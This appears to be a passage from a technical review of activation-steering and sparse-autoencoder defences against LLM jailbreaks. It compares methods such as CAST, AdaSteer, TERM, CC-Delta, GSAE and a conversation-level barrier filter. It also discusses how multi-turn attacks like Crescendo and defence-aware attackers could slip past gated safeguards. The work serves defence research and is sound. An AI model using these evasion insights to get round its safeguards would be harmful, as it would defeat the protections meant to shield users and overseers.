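AdaSteer hardly affected general answer quality. On AlpacaEval, a judge compares answers with those of the original model, and 50% means no change. AdaSteer scored between 48.3% and 50.0%, while CAST scored 37.7% on Llama-3.1-8B.

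CAST worked well on plain harmful prompts but did poorly on jailbreaks, and it stopped none of the cipher attacks on any of the three models. According to Zhao and colleagues, CAST's condition separates plain harmful requests from harmless ones, and jailbreaks resemble the harmless ones. All seven attacks fit in one prompt and the models had no tools, so AdaSteer's results don't cover multi-turn attacks or agents. The main test also used existing attacks rather than ones designed with knowledge of AdaSteer.

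### A learned steering field

Defences trained on known jailbreaks may fail against new ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Steering Beyond the Support* by training AlphaSteer on Mistral-7B with different sets of attacks. They used StrongREJECT, in which a small model scores how specific and harmful each reply is, and reported the average score rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. When they trained AlphaSteer on GCG alone, the average score was 8.8% under GCG but 32.3% under five other attacks. Adding two of those five to the training set made the defence work against those two, but the average for the other three was still 29.6%.

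Their alternative needs no examples of jailbreak prompts. It learns a function f that gives each activation a number, higher for refused requests than for others. The gradient of f at an activation points in the direction in which f rises fastest, and the defence takes several small steps that way:

h_{k+1} = h_k + η ∇f(h_k)

The direction and size of the push depend on the starting activation. Where the gradient of f is close to zero, the activation barely moves. Training encourages this for harmless requests by penalising nonzero gradients at their activations.

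Chen and colleagues simulate jailbreaks inside the model to find where f should be steep. They take activations from harmful requests that the model refuses and add vectors that make it comply. Training alternates between looking for simulated jailbreaks that the current field corrects poorly and updating the field to correct them.

They tested the result with GCG and five other single-prompt attacks. They measured over-refusal on borderline questions from OR-Bench. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the figure without the defence first, then the figure with it.

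| Model | Average StrongREJECT score | Over-refusal | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.9% → 4.0% | 7.4% → 16.6% | 78.3% → 77.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.7% → 5.3% | 1.7% → 20.7% | 43.0% → 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% → 4.5% | 4.6% → 23.3% | 89.9% → 85.9% |

Circuit breakers gave about the same protection on Llama-3-8B, with a score of 3.9%, but refused 49.0% of the borderline questions. The learned field therefore does better on this trade-off. It is clearly not close to zero on all harmless activations, though, because the defended models refused two to twelve times as many borderline questions as the originals. This may underestimate the increase, since 500 of the training prompts also came from OR-Bench.

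Some of the six attacks, such as PAIR and TAP, use the model's replies to rewrite a prompt many times. The model still receives each version as a new single prompt, so none of the six is a multi-turn attack in the sense used here. The experiments did not include tools.

### Scaling the model's own updates

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, steer without a refusal direction. Their method watches how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. The measure is normalised entropy,

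H = −(1 / log n) Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of attention on token i and n is the number of tokens. H is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 1 if it is spread evenly. If the model divides its attention equally between two of four tokens, H is 0.5.

TERM first measures H on the last part of the prompt, then tracks how far H rises above that level while the model writes its reply. A persistent rise increases a control signal C. The method uses C to rescale what one layer adds to the activation:

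h_out = h_in + ωR, with ω = 1 − βC

Here R is the layer's normal update, β sets the sensitivity, and ω cannot go below −1. When C is small, the layer works almost normally. When C is large, the layer's update shrinks or reverses. Most of the protection seems to come from the reversal. When Dang and colleagues prevented ω from going negative, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 41.7% of attacks, down from 97.0% and close to the undefended model's 38.1%.

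The TERM experiments used the same three models and seven attacks as Zhao and colleagues. The average attack success rate was 3.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% on Qwen2.5-7B and 10.7% on Gemma-2-9B, and over-refusal was lower than with AdaSteer on all three. AlpacaEval scores stayed between 48.8% and 51.9%, and the model kept 94.3% of its normal speed.

Dang and colleagues' attack results for the seven rival defences are identical to those in Zhao and colleagues' paper, which suggests that Dang and colleagues reused them instead of running the tests again. If so, TERM and its rivals may have been tested under different conditions. The cipher attack results give some reason to suspect this. In the table with those figures, the three undefended models resisted 0% of cipher attacks, whereas in Dang and colleagues' tests on nine other undefended models, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters,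 every model resisted at least 91%. TERM's near-perfect results on this attack may therefore partly reflect how the judge treats cipher replies. Without the cipher attack, TERM still beats AdaSteer on Llama and Qwen, but the two are level on Gemma.

TERM's effect on the nine other models, each compared directly with its own undefended version, varied a lot. It lowered the average ASR from 55.4% to 13.0% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 33.3% to 31.6% on Qwen3-8B. On Gemma3-4B, it lowered the ASR from 57.3% to 36.7%, while over-refusal rose from 8.7% to 11.7%.

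All of these attacks were single-turn, and the models did not use tools. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work. A conversation could affect how TERM performs because TERM takes its reference level from the end of the prompt, which the attacker writes.

### Side effects on other behaviour

Over-refusal tests and mathematics scores cover only some of what steering can change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for changes across 18 datasets that measure things like bias, flattery, truthfulness, moral judgement and reasoning. They applied five steering methods to models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their measure of side effects is

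E = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

taken over all the datasets that the steering did not target. If steering changed two such scores by 3 and 4 percentage points, E would be about 3.5. Squaring means that gains and losses both count as side effects.

The refusal experiments tested steering that makes a model refuse less, the opposite of a defence. They did not test steering towards refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse all prompts. The models also already complied with fewer than 5% of the plain harmful prompts, so there was little left to improve. The refusal results are therefore only indirect evidence about the side effects of a defence.

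Removing refusal made the models more likely to flatter the user and to prolong conversations unnecessarily. It also damaged moral judgement in Llama-3.1-8B, but had a negligible effect on it in Qwen2.5-7B. Reasoning scores barely changed under any kind of steering, so a team that checked only reasoning benchmarks could miss most of the damage.

Some side effects directly affected safety. Steering Llama-3.1-8B to reduce contradictions of its source text left the model partly jailbroken, even with a CAST-style gate. In general, gating gave a better balance between intended and unintended effects, but it worked badly for steering against bias. The prompts about bias looked so much like the ordinary prompts used for calibration that the gate opened when it shouldn't have. Siu and colleagues did not use multi-turn attacks or tools, so their results don't show whether side effects build up over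 a long conversation.

### Whether a gate would open during a conversation

CAST, AdaSteer and the learned field all avoid making the model refuse harmless requests by recognising their activations. A multi-turn attack might evade these defences by keeping the activations in the harmless region, which the experiments above did not test. CAST's gate might then never open, and the learned field might have almost no gradient. AdaSteer could leave the model easier to attack than if it had no defence, because it would treat the attacker's request as harmless and push the model towards answering it.

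The evidence for this inference is indirect. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a probe trained on single-turn text classifies replies under Crescendo as benign, and a gate trained on similar text could make the same mistake. CAST's failure on cipher attacks also shows that a disguised request can get past a gate even in a single prompt.

However, Husieva and Alvarez found that the harmfulness signal in the attacker's messages grew stronger as the attack went on, so it matters which tokens the gate checks. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) notes that the official CAST software checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt. In a chat, the prompt at each turn includes the conversation so far, so the gate could open at any turn, but it would not react to a harmful reply while the model was writing it. A condition vector made from multi-turn conversations might work better than one made from single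 requests, but a proper test would have to record whether the gate opens at each turn of an attack.

*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) comes closest to testing steering in this situation. The researchers ran Crescendo and ActorAttack against Qwen3.5-4B, with another language model as the attacker. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the replies, and only specific and convincing harmful answers counted as successes. One defence was ordinary refusal steering, applied at every token with no gate. It worked reasonably well against single-prompt attacks, including when long stretches of unrelated text came before the attack. It did much worse than the study's new methods against the multi-turn attacks.

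The new methods learn from about 18,000 synthetic documents that show an AI behaving well in difficult situations, with no harmful requests or jailbreaks among them. One version stores what it learns as a small change to the weights. Another steers activations with

h′ = h + α ReLU(w · h + b) v

where w, b and v are learned. The ReLU term is zero for some activations and grows for others, so it sets the strength as well as opening or closing a gate. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second set of adapters on documents about careful work that contained no moral content, and subtracted their effect. This should cancel what the adapters learn about style and format.

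After this subtraction, the new methods raised the share of multi-turn attacks that the model resisted by about 30 percentage points over the undefended model. This was more than three times the gain from refusal steering, so refusal steering gained less than about 10 points. Refusal steering had no gate that could stay shut, so a closed gate can't explain its weakness. The refusal direction itself seems to be a poor defence against this kind of escalation. The ReLU version learned directions orthogonal to it.

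Along with the improvement, over-refusal rose by 10 to 18 points, about as much as with refusal steering, and the model did worse at coding and at calling tools. The effects were smaller and less consistent in three other model families. The study also tested whether the model, given simulated tools such as email, would leak embarrassing information for its own ends, but this test did not involve a multi-turn jailbreak.

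te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MASCing*, report a larger gain with a method that has no gate at all. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Their defence adds fixed values to the router's scores so that experts associated with refusal are more likely to be chosen. It is a relative of activation steering that changes routing scores instead of the main activation vector.

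To choose the values, they trained a small recurrent network to predict from a whole prompt's routing scores whether the model would behave as desired. They then searched for a few changes to the scores that would raise the predicted chance of desired behaviour. Across seven models, the average share of multi-turn jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 47.5% to 16.1%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 4.3%. If the result holds elsewhere, constant steering does not have to cause heavy over-refusal, at least when it acts on a few well-chosen parts of the model. The result is weak evidence about gates like CAST's, because this defence is always on.

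### Attackers who know about the defence

A steering defence that stops existing attacks may fail against one designed for it. Chen and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B by letting GCG optimise its text against the steered model. The StrongREJECT score rose from 7.1% to 12.6%, and to 15.5% when the attacker also had access to the steering field. This roughly doubled the original score, but it remained far below the undefended model's 63.3%. The test covers one model and one single-prompt attack, and other attacks might exploit the same access better.

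The adaptive test by te Lintelo and colleagues gave attackers less information. They knew that the defence was present and how it worked, but they did not know the values it added and could see only the model's replies. An attack counted as successful if any reply within a fixed number of attempts was harmful. Attacks succeeded in 69.3% of cases without the defence and 25.7% with it. The test did not measure the advantage an attacker would gain from reading the router's scores.

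Models that use tools can also be attacked through instructions hidden in the material they read. *CounterSteer* (2026) tested steering against adaptive attacks of this kind and reports that steering prevented the attacker from taking over the tools, but could not reliably stop the attacker from changing the details of a legitimate tool call.

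## Controlled experiments with sparse-autoencoder steering

A steering vector made by subtracting one group's average activation from another's contains every difference between the two groups of examples, including differences in topic and style that have little to do with refusal. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into thousands of features, so a defender can in principle strengthen a feature for refusal and leave the rest alone. When researchers at EleutherAI and Microsoft tried this against Crescendo, the attack succeeded less often, but the model became much worse at answering ordinary questions. Researchers have reported smaller losses in performance with two later methods, but their tests did not include multi-turn attacks.

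### Changing a feature and returning to the model

The defender encodes the activation h at one layer as feature strengths f, changes one or more of them to get f′, and decodes the result. To make up for the information that decoding loses, the defender also works out the reconstruction error,

e = h − (W₂f + b₂)

and adds it back:

h′ = W₂f′ + b₂ + e

The next layer receives h′ in place of h, and the model carries on from there.

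Clamping replaces the strength f_i of one feature with a fixed value c. Decoding is linear, so the unchanged features cancel and the formula shrinks to

h′ = h + (c − f_i)w_i

where w_i is the direction that feature i adds during decoding. Clamping is therefore a kind of activation steering, in which the push along w_i gets smaller as the feature's own strength approaches c.

Suppose an SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and no b₂. It encodes h = (2, 1) as strengths of 1.5, 0.8 and 0, which decode to (1.5, 0.8) and leave an error of (0.5, 0.2). Clamping the third feature's strength to 5 changes the decoded activation to (4.5, 4.8). Adding the error gives (5, 5), which is the same as adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to h. If the third feature's strength had already been 2, clamping would have added only 3 × (0.6, 0.8).

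### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. They trained SAEs at six layers on about two billion tokens, mostly web text with some conversations and jailbreaks, and used the one at layer 6 because it had by far the lowest training loss. This top-k SAE had 24,576 features and, for each token, kept the 32 strongest and set the others to zero.

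The researchers found the refusal feature with a single prompt. They asked the model for a manual on making an incendiary weapon and listed the 52 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. Then they clamped each feature in turn to 12 and ran the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised requests. Only 13 of the 52 features raised the refusal rate for harmful prompts. The other 39 lowered it, some only slightly and one to 34%, so a feature's presence in a refusal is poor evidence that it causes refusals. Feature 22373 had the largest effect, raising refusals of harmful prompts from about 58% to 97%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from about 6% to 65%.

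For the multi-turn test, O'Brien and colleagues ran Crescendo with GPT-4o as the attacker. The five objectives were the weapon manual, vaccine misinformation, a text blaming women for the gender pay gap, malware and a racist manifesto. They ran 90 to 110 conversations of up to ten turns for each objective. An attack counted as successful if a language-model judge found any reply in the conversation harmful. For comparison, they tested the model with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told it to avoid harmful content and to stop engaging with users who kept asking for the same thing in different ways.

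| Measure | No defence | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo ASR | 55.92% | 29.36% | 42.74% | 32.58% |
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.33% | 69.50% | 90.65% | 96.02% |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.03% | 18.10% | 40.63% | 68.36% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 21.60% | 55.20% | 36.40% | 45.60% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.80% | 68.00% | 58.62% | 35.98% |
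| GSM8K accuracy | 82.50% | 83.50% | 69.98% | 35.56% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Clamping at 12 therefore removed most of the model's above-chance accuracy on that exam, and more than half of its accuracy in school mathematics. It cut Crescendo's average success rate by about two-fifths. Most of the reduction came from three objectives: the weapon manual fell from 87.6% to 45.5%, malware from 79.8% to 40.4% and the manifesto from 66.7% to 42.6%. The researchers used the weapon manual request to find the feature, but success also fell on the other two, so the effect wasn't confined to that topic.

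The steered model refused two-thirds of harmless WildGuard prompts and was still jailbroken in about a third of its Crescendo conversations. Refusing a single prompt is easier than resisting attack over a whole conversation, since an attacker with ten turns and the option of backtracking needs to find only one wording that works. This is consistent with Lowet and Kurzeja's finding that ordinary refusal steering also did worse on multi-turn attacks than on single prompts.

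The study does not settle whether clamping or the system prompt is the better defence. In the figures above, the system prompt has a slightly lower attack success rate and almost no loss on the exams. But a second set of Crescendo results, apparently with the same system prompt, gives an average success rate of 71.2%, which is more than 40 points higher. That gap is larger than any difference between defences in the table. For malware alone, the rate is 7.8% in one set and 100% in the other. O'Brien and colleagues see the discrepancy as a sign of how hard it is to use a language model as judge. The second set also seems to be smaller, since its percentages fit about 32 conversations per objective. Clamping probably does lower the attack success rate, because the measured drop is large and grows with the clamp value, but the exact size of the drop is doubtful.

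Neither clamping nor Crescendo was designed with the other in mind. The attacker adjusted its messages to the model's replies without knowing which feature the defender had changed. The model had no tools in any of these tests.

### Weaker clamps and other attacks

How much clamping reduces a model's general performance depends a good deal on the attack it has to stop. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal features to 4, the success rate of GCG suffixes fell from 53.75% to 13.00%, while MMLU fell from 68.80% to 65.79% and GSM8K rose slightly. They suggest that GCG works by suppressing refusal, which would explain why it succeeds less often when the refusal features are held on. However, the suffixes were optimised against the unsteered model, so an attacker who optimised against the clamped model might do better.

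Stopping PAIR, which rewrites a single prompt after reading the model's replies, took a much stronger clamp. With feature 22373 clamped at 4, PAIR's average success rate was 86.9%, compared with 91.4% against the undefended model. It fell to 41.1% at 10 and 10.0% at 12, but the clamp of 12 severely damaged ordinary answers. The Crescendo tests used only clamps of 10 and 12, so they don't show how well a mild clamp would work in a conversation, though the PAIR results suggest it might not help much.

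The results also depended on the choice of feature. Clamping feature 20528 to 12 made the model refuse 79.1% of harmful WildGuard prompts and 19.5% of harmless ones, and GSM8K accuracy stayed at 76.9%. Feature 22373 gave more protection but had much worse side effects. The researchers did not run Crescendo with feature 20528. The table therefore shows the side effects of feature 22373, which they selected for its strong effect on refusals.

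### Why ordinary answers got worse

Over-refusal doesn't explain the fall in exam scores. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers and found none. The model gave wrong answers instead, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than it did without steering. Accuracy dropped in every group of subjects. It fell from 81% to 27% in world history and from 35% to 30% in college mathematics, where it was already low.

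They suggest that refusal features may be entangled with the model's general capabilities. If so, the model also relies on the refusal feature, or on parts of the activation that overlap with it, for unrelated tasks. Turning the feature up would then disrupt those tasks, even with a carefully chosen clamp value.

A control experiment in the same study suggests that strong feature steering in general reduces accuracy, not just steering with the refusal feature, at least with this SAE. When the researchers amplified a feature that makes the model talk about philosophy, benchmark accuracy sometimes fell even further than with the refusal feature. One steered reply credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The cause could still be entanglement, if most features are mixed up with one another. Or any large enough change could move the activation outside the range that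 later layers can handle.

Two experiments would help separate these explanations. One is to push the activation equally far along random directions and many unrelated features, then compare the losses. If the losses were similar, the size of the push would be the more likely cause. The other is to set the refusal feature to zero while the model answers ordinary questions. If the model needs the feature to answer them, accuracy should fall even without a push towards refusal. A larger SAE might also help, since O'Brien and colleagues note that finer features could allow more precise steering.

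They also tried multiplying the feature's existing strength instead of setting it to a fixed value. Multiplying by 100 left MMLU at 67.7% but raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 21.6% to 32.8%. Multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU to 1.8%, well below random guessing, presumably because the model stopped giving valid answers. The feature must therefore have been at least slightly active on the exam questions, since multiplying zero would have changed nothing. This is only weak evidence that the model uses the feature on those questions, because multiplying by 500 can turn slight noise into a large change in the activations.

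Steering had the fewest side effects when the clamp of 12 was applied only to prompts that a separate classifier flagged as harmful. The model then refused 85.9% of harmful WildGuard prompts and 9.1% of harmless ones, and scored 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K. But the test used only single prompts, and the protection depends on the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks can fool such classifiers, and an attacker could try to do this with a conversation made of innocent-looking messages.

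### CC-Delta: comparing the same request in two contexts

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) presented Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta) in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. CC-Delta compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak prompt to find the features that the jailbreak changed, rather than searching for features linked to refusal.

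The comparison uses only the words that the two prompts share. For each pair, the method averages every feature over the tokens of the plain request, averages it again over the same tokens inside the jailbreak, and subtracts:

d = mean f(plain request) − mean f(same tokens in the jailbreak)

If a feature averages 4 in the plain request and 1 in the jailbreak, the difference d is 3. The comparison covers only the words that both prompts share, because a long role-play template would otherwise fill the result with role-play features.

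CC-Delta then drops any feature that changes in more than 95% of the pairs, since such a change probably reflects the templates' common style. It applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the rest and removes features whose differences aren't consistently positive or consistently negative. The test doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve. With more than 65,000 features, some would pass by chance, so the method corrects for the number of tests. It ranks the remaining features by the size of their median difference relative to the spread of their differences, and keeps the top n.

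Steering shifts these features by their average difference Δ over all pairs:

f′ = f + α(m ⊙ Δ)

Here m is 1 for selected features and 0 for others, ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and α sets the strength. The method then decodes f′ and adds the error e. Since f cancels in the same way as before, the whole procedure amounts to

h′ = h + v, with v = αW₂(m ⊙ Δ)

The vector v is the same for every token and every prompt, so CC-Delta has no gate and steers harmless prompts as strongly as harmful ones. The SAE provides a better choice of direction, but it is no longer needed once the defender has computed v, so the defence runs as fast as any other constant steering.

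Assogba and colleagues tested four models with publicly available SAEs. They used five jailbreak templates to select features, then tested on new requests with thirteen attacks: those five templates, seven other templates or rewriting methods, and PAIR. Their safety score is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score, so higher is better. They measured utility with MMLU, the fluency of the replies, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer. The table gives the safest setting at which none of these three utility measures fell by more than 10 points, and it excludes PAIR. CAA is constant steering computed from the ordinary activations of the same pairs, and the reminder is a short written request for the model to behave responsibly.

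| Model | No defence | Reminder | CAA | CC-Delta | IFEval, without and with CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 65.7 → 56.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 81.1 → 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 84.5 → 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 80.2 → 72.8 |

CC-Delta clearly beat CAA on Llama and Qwen, but only narrowly on the Gemma models. MMLU scores fell by less than three points on all four models, while IFEval scores fell by 7 to 9 points. Assogba and colleagues found that instruction-following declined roughly in line with the gain in safety. The reminder did better than CC-Delta on Llama and gave more than half of CC-Delta's gain on the other three models, while IFEval scores either barely changed or improved. It is therefore not obvious that changing activations is worth the effort at this level of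 protection.

CC-Delta's advantage is that the defender can increase its strength, but doing so soon degrades the model's replies. At the strongest setting, Qwen's safety score was 99.2 and its MMLU accuracy was still 73.4%. However, its IFEval score had fallen to 30.0%, and the judge rated its replies to harmful requests as barely readable. Nonsensical replies count as safe in the safety score, and the MMLU score alone would not have shown the damage.

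PAIR was much harder to stop. It reduced the undefended models' safety scores to 17–22. With losses again limited to 10 points, CC-Delta raised them to 25–36 and CAA to 18–24. With losses of up to 25 points allowed, CC-Delta reached 63–68 on three models but only 34 on Gemma-2-9B. OpenAI's moderation filter, applied to the prompts, gave scores of 36–39 without changing the models. The utility measures don't count harmless prompts that the filter would block, so this comparison somewhat favours it.

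None of the thirteen attacks was a multi-turn conversation, and the models had no tools. PAIR adapts to the steered model's replies but does not use any knowledge of the defence.

CC-Delta would also be difficult to train on Crescendo, because the method requires the harmful request to appear word for word in the jailbreak, and a Crescendo attacker avoids writing it down. The features would have to transfer from single prompts. They did transfer to attacks that completely rewrote the request, which is somewhat encouraging, but those attacks still put the whole request in one prompt.

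### What makes the selection work

Assogba and colleagues argue that earlier attempts at SAE steering did badly because they changed only a handful of features, often chosen by their labels, whereas CC-Delta usually needed tens or hundreds. On Llama, comparing all the tokens instead of only the shared ones worsened the balance between safety and utility, as did dropping the statistical test. Making both changes left the model safe but nearly useless. Comparing only the shared tokens did not help CAA, so this method of comparison seems to need sparse features to work.

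The selected features are hard to interpret. The highest-ranked one on Llama has a label about freedom of speech and assembly, which sounds relevant, but others in the top 25 have labels about musicians, health drinks and Java classes. All 25 were weaker in the jailbreaks than in the plain requests, and most were inactive in the jailbreaks. The jailbreaks in this test may therefore work partly by switching off features that the harmful request would normally switch on, and CC-Delta pushes towards restoring them. It is not known whether Crescendo switches off the same features.

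### A graph term and two gates

The usual training objective for an SAE treats its features as independent. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025) argue that this works poorly for refusal, because refusal seems to depend on patterns spread over many entries of the activation vector. An ordinary SAE might split such a pattern among several weak features.

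Their method, GSAE, first builds a graph in which each entry of the activation is a node. It connects two entries if they rise and fall together over a set of harmful and harmless prompts, with a weight A that measures how closely they do so. During training it adds a penalty for each feature direction w:

Σ A_uv (w_u / √deg_u − w_v / √deg_v)²

The sum runs over connected pairs u and v, and deg is the total weight of an entry's connections. For two entries connected only to each other, the penalty reduces to (w_u − w_v)². The penalty is 0 for a feature that gives both entries a weight of 0.6, and 0.64 for one that gives them weights of 0.6 and −0.2. Training therefore favours features that weight closely connected entries similarly. The other terms in the objective encourage accurate reconstruction, few active features, and features that a probe can use to tell harmful prompts from harmless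 ones.

Yeon and colleagues then chose about 5,200 directions, roughly 2% of those available, and steered with a weighted combination of them. Each direction had to be smooth on the graph, help predict harmfulness, and reduce harmful answers when they tried it on the model. Steering changes the activation directly along these directions, so it needs no clamping or decoding step while the model runs.

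The gates control when steering happens. Before the model answers, a classifier uses the SAE features to estimate how risky the prompt is. High-risk prompts get a fixed refusal, and low-risk prompts get an ordinary answer with no steering. For prompts in between, the classifier also scores each token of the reply. Steering starts after several risky tokens in a row and stops after several safe ones, which keeps it from switching on and off rapidly.

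The main tests used Llama-3-8B-base, which has no safety training and so leaves more room for improvement than a chat model. They measured safety as the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would score 0.

| Version | JailbreakBench | XSTest | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −8.2 | −0.2 | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| Standard SAE, both gates | 58.8 | 58.5 | 70.2% | 75.9% |
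| GSAE, no gates | 61.7 | 58.6 | 62.6% | 65.7% |
| GSAE, input gate only | 69.9 | 69.4 | 69.1% | 72.6% |
| GSAE, both gates | 78.9 | 77.3 | 70.4% | 74.7% |

TriviaQA is a test of general knowledge. The standard SAE in the second row used the same selection of directions and gates, so the graph term accounts for the gain of about 20 points on JailbreakBench. It is less clear how much of that gain comes from better steering, because the classifier behind the gates also uses the SAE's features, and a better classifier would raise the score by itself.

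The graph term didn't reduce the accuracy lost to steering. Averaged over TriviaQA, GSM8K and a test of truthfulness, accuracy fell by 4.2 points with GSAE and by 3.6 with the standard SAE. The gates did reduce the loss, since GSAE without them lost about 12 points. The full system also slowed the model from 208 to 171 tokens per second, compared with 45 when Llama Guard, a separate safety model, was run on both prompts and replies.

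Yeon and colleagues compared GSAE with a simpler method that pushed activations towards the average for safe prompts. Under the simpler method, a harmfulness probe kept only 0.31 of its signal and the model refused 57.5% of harmful prompts. With GSAE, the probe kept 0.87 of its signal and the model refused 95.8%. Making a harmful request look harmless inside the model is evidently a poor way to get a refusal, which fits the finding of Zhao, Huang and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

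GSAE resisted attackers fairly well when they could not see the defence. The model refused 86.9% of harmful requests under GCG and 71.2% under an adaptive attack that combined templates with a search for suffixes. When the attacker also had the steering directions, their weights and the gate thresholds, refusals fell to 51.9%, so the defence depends partly on keeping the steering module secret. Each attack produced a single prompt, and the models had no tools.

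### Whether the cost has gone

The two studies steered their models by very different amounts, so CC-Delta's small losses on MMLU can't be compared directly with Phi-3 Mini's collapse. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, which allows a rough comparison. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature to 1, refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 67.5%, MMLU fell by about one point, and GSM8K improved. CC-Delta's mild setting raised safety by 6.6 points and lowered MMLU by 0.8. With a clamp of 3, O'Brien and colleagues' older method raised refusals to 82.2% but reduced GSM8K to 7.1%.

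The measures of safety differ, so the comparison can't rank the methods. It shows that a mild clamp already reduced performance only slightly, and that much of the apparent improvement could come from aiming for less protection. CC-Delta probably chooses better directions than constant steering in ordinary activations, since Assogba and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts. But strong settings still severely damage the model's performance, and Phi-3 Mini was not tested on IFEval, where even the mild settings did noticeable harm.

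GSAE avoids most of the performance loss by not steering harmless prompts, and a gate did the same for Phi-3 Mini, bringing its MMLU score back to within three points of normal. Both results depend on the gate telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, which Crescendo can make harder. GSAE checks the reply token by token only if a first gate has already flagged the prompt as somewhat risky, so it would miss a reply that turns harmful halfway through if the prompt looked harmless. That gate uses an average over the whole prompt. If a chat system passes it the full conversation, the many harmless words could outweigh a few suspicious ones in the latest message.

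## Barrier functions: guarantees for a conversation, and later tests of them

A gate that judges only the current text can pass a harmless message that leaves the model one step away from a harmful reply. In control theory, which engineers use to keep machines within safe limits, a set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts inside the set always stays inside it. A car travelling at full speed towards a wall ten metres away hasn't crashed, but it is outside any forward invariant set of safe states because braking can't prevent the crash. Hu, Robey and Liu (2026) applied this idea to conversations in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*. Their filter greatly reduced the success of some multi-turn attacks, but its formal guarantee is much weaker than it first appears.

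### When a conversation counts as safe

Hu and colleagues start with S₀, the set of replies that the operator accepts. They then define S_I, a smaller set within S₀, made up of replies after which no plausible user message can lead to an unacceptable reply. The model is invariantly safe if, whenever all its replies so far are in S_I, its next reply is also in S_I for any plausible user message.

A reply can therefore be acceptable and still be unsafe in this sense. For example, a summary of how thieves plan robberies in films is acceptable, so it is in S₀, but it is not in S_I if one natural follow-up question would make the model turn it into a real plan.

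### A state computed from text

To apply the definition, the filter needs a numerical summary of the conversation, which Hu and colleagues call the state. They do not take it from the protected model's activations. A separate, much smaller model converts each user message into an embedding u_k, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. A small network f then updates the state:

x_k = f(x_{k−1}, u_k), starting from x_0 = 0

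During training, another network predicts the embedding of the model's reply from x_k and u_k, so the state has to retain whatever in the earlier messages helps to predict the reply.

The filter needs only text, so it also works with closed models such as GPT-4o. Hu and colleagues call the method steering, but it changes nothing inside the model and is not strictly an activation-based defence.

Another limitation is that the state update uses only the user's messages, so a conversation in which the model refused every request gets the same state as one in which it answered the same requests in full. In a Crescendo attack, the filter has to infer from the user's questions alone what the model has already written.

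### The score and the filter

A second small network predicts how harmful the next reply will be. For training, GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 5, and Hu and colleagues counted only a 5 as unsafe. From the previous state and the new message, the network estimates the probability p of each rating before the model has written anything. The safety predictor h, which here is a score and not an activation, is

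h(x_{k−1}, u_k) = p(5) − the largest of p(1), p(2), p(3) and p(4)

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.30 to a rating of 5, 0.25 to a rating of 4, and 0.15 to each of the others. Then h = 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, which is on the unsafe side of zero even though the network's probabilities make an acceptable reply more likely than not.

The filter rejects a message if h + η ≥ 0, where η is a threshold of zero or more. A larger η makes the filter stricter. The model never receives a rejected message.

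The barrier function asks a harder question about the state itself:

φ_k(x) = max h(x, û) + η

The maximum is taken over every plausible next message û. The state is safe if φ_k is negative, because then even the worst of those messages would score below the threshold. In use, the filter scores only the message that has arrived and never computes this maximum, so it is a harmfulness classifier with a memory of earlier messages.

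### A conversation of six turns

Hu and colleagues illustrate the filter with a Crescendo attack meant to elicit instructions for robbing a bank. The attacker asks about heist films, then requests a plan in the sixth message. GPT-4o rated the first five replies between 1 and 3, and the sixth reply a 5. The table gives the published score for each message and the same score with η = 0.001 added.

| Message | h | h + 0.001 |
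|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5567 | −0.5557 |
| 2 | −0.6227 | −0.6217 |
| 3 | −0.0010 | 0.0000 |
| 4 | −0.0011 | −0.0001 |
| 5 | −0.2174 | −0.2164 |
| 6 | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |
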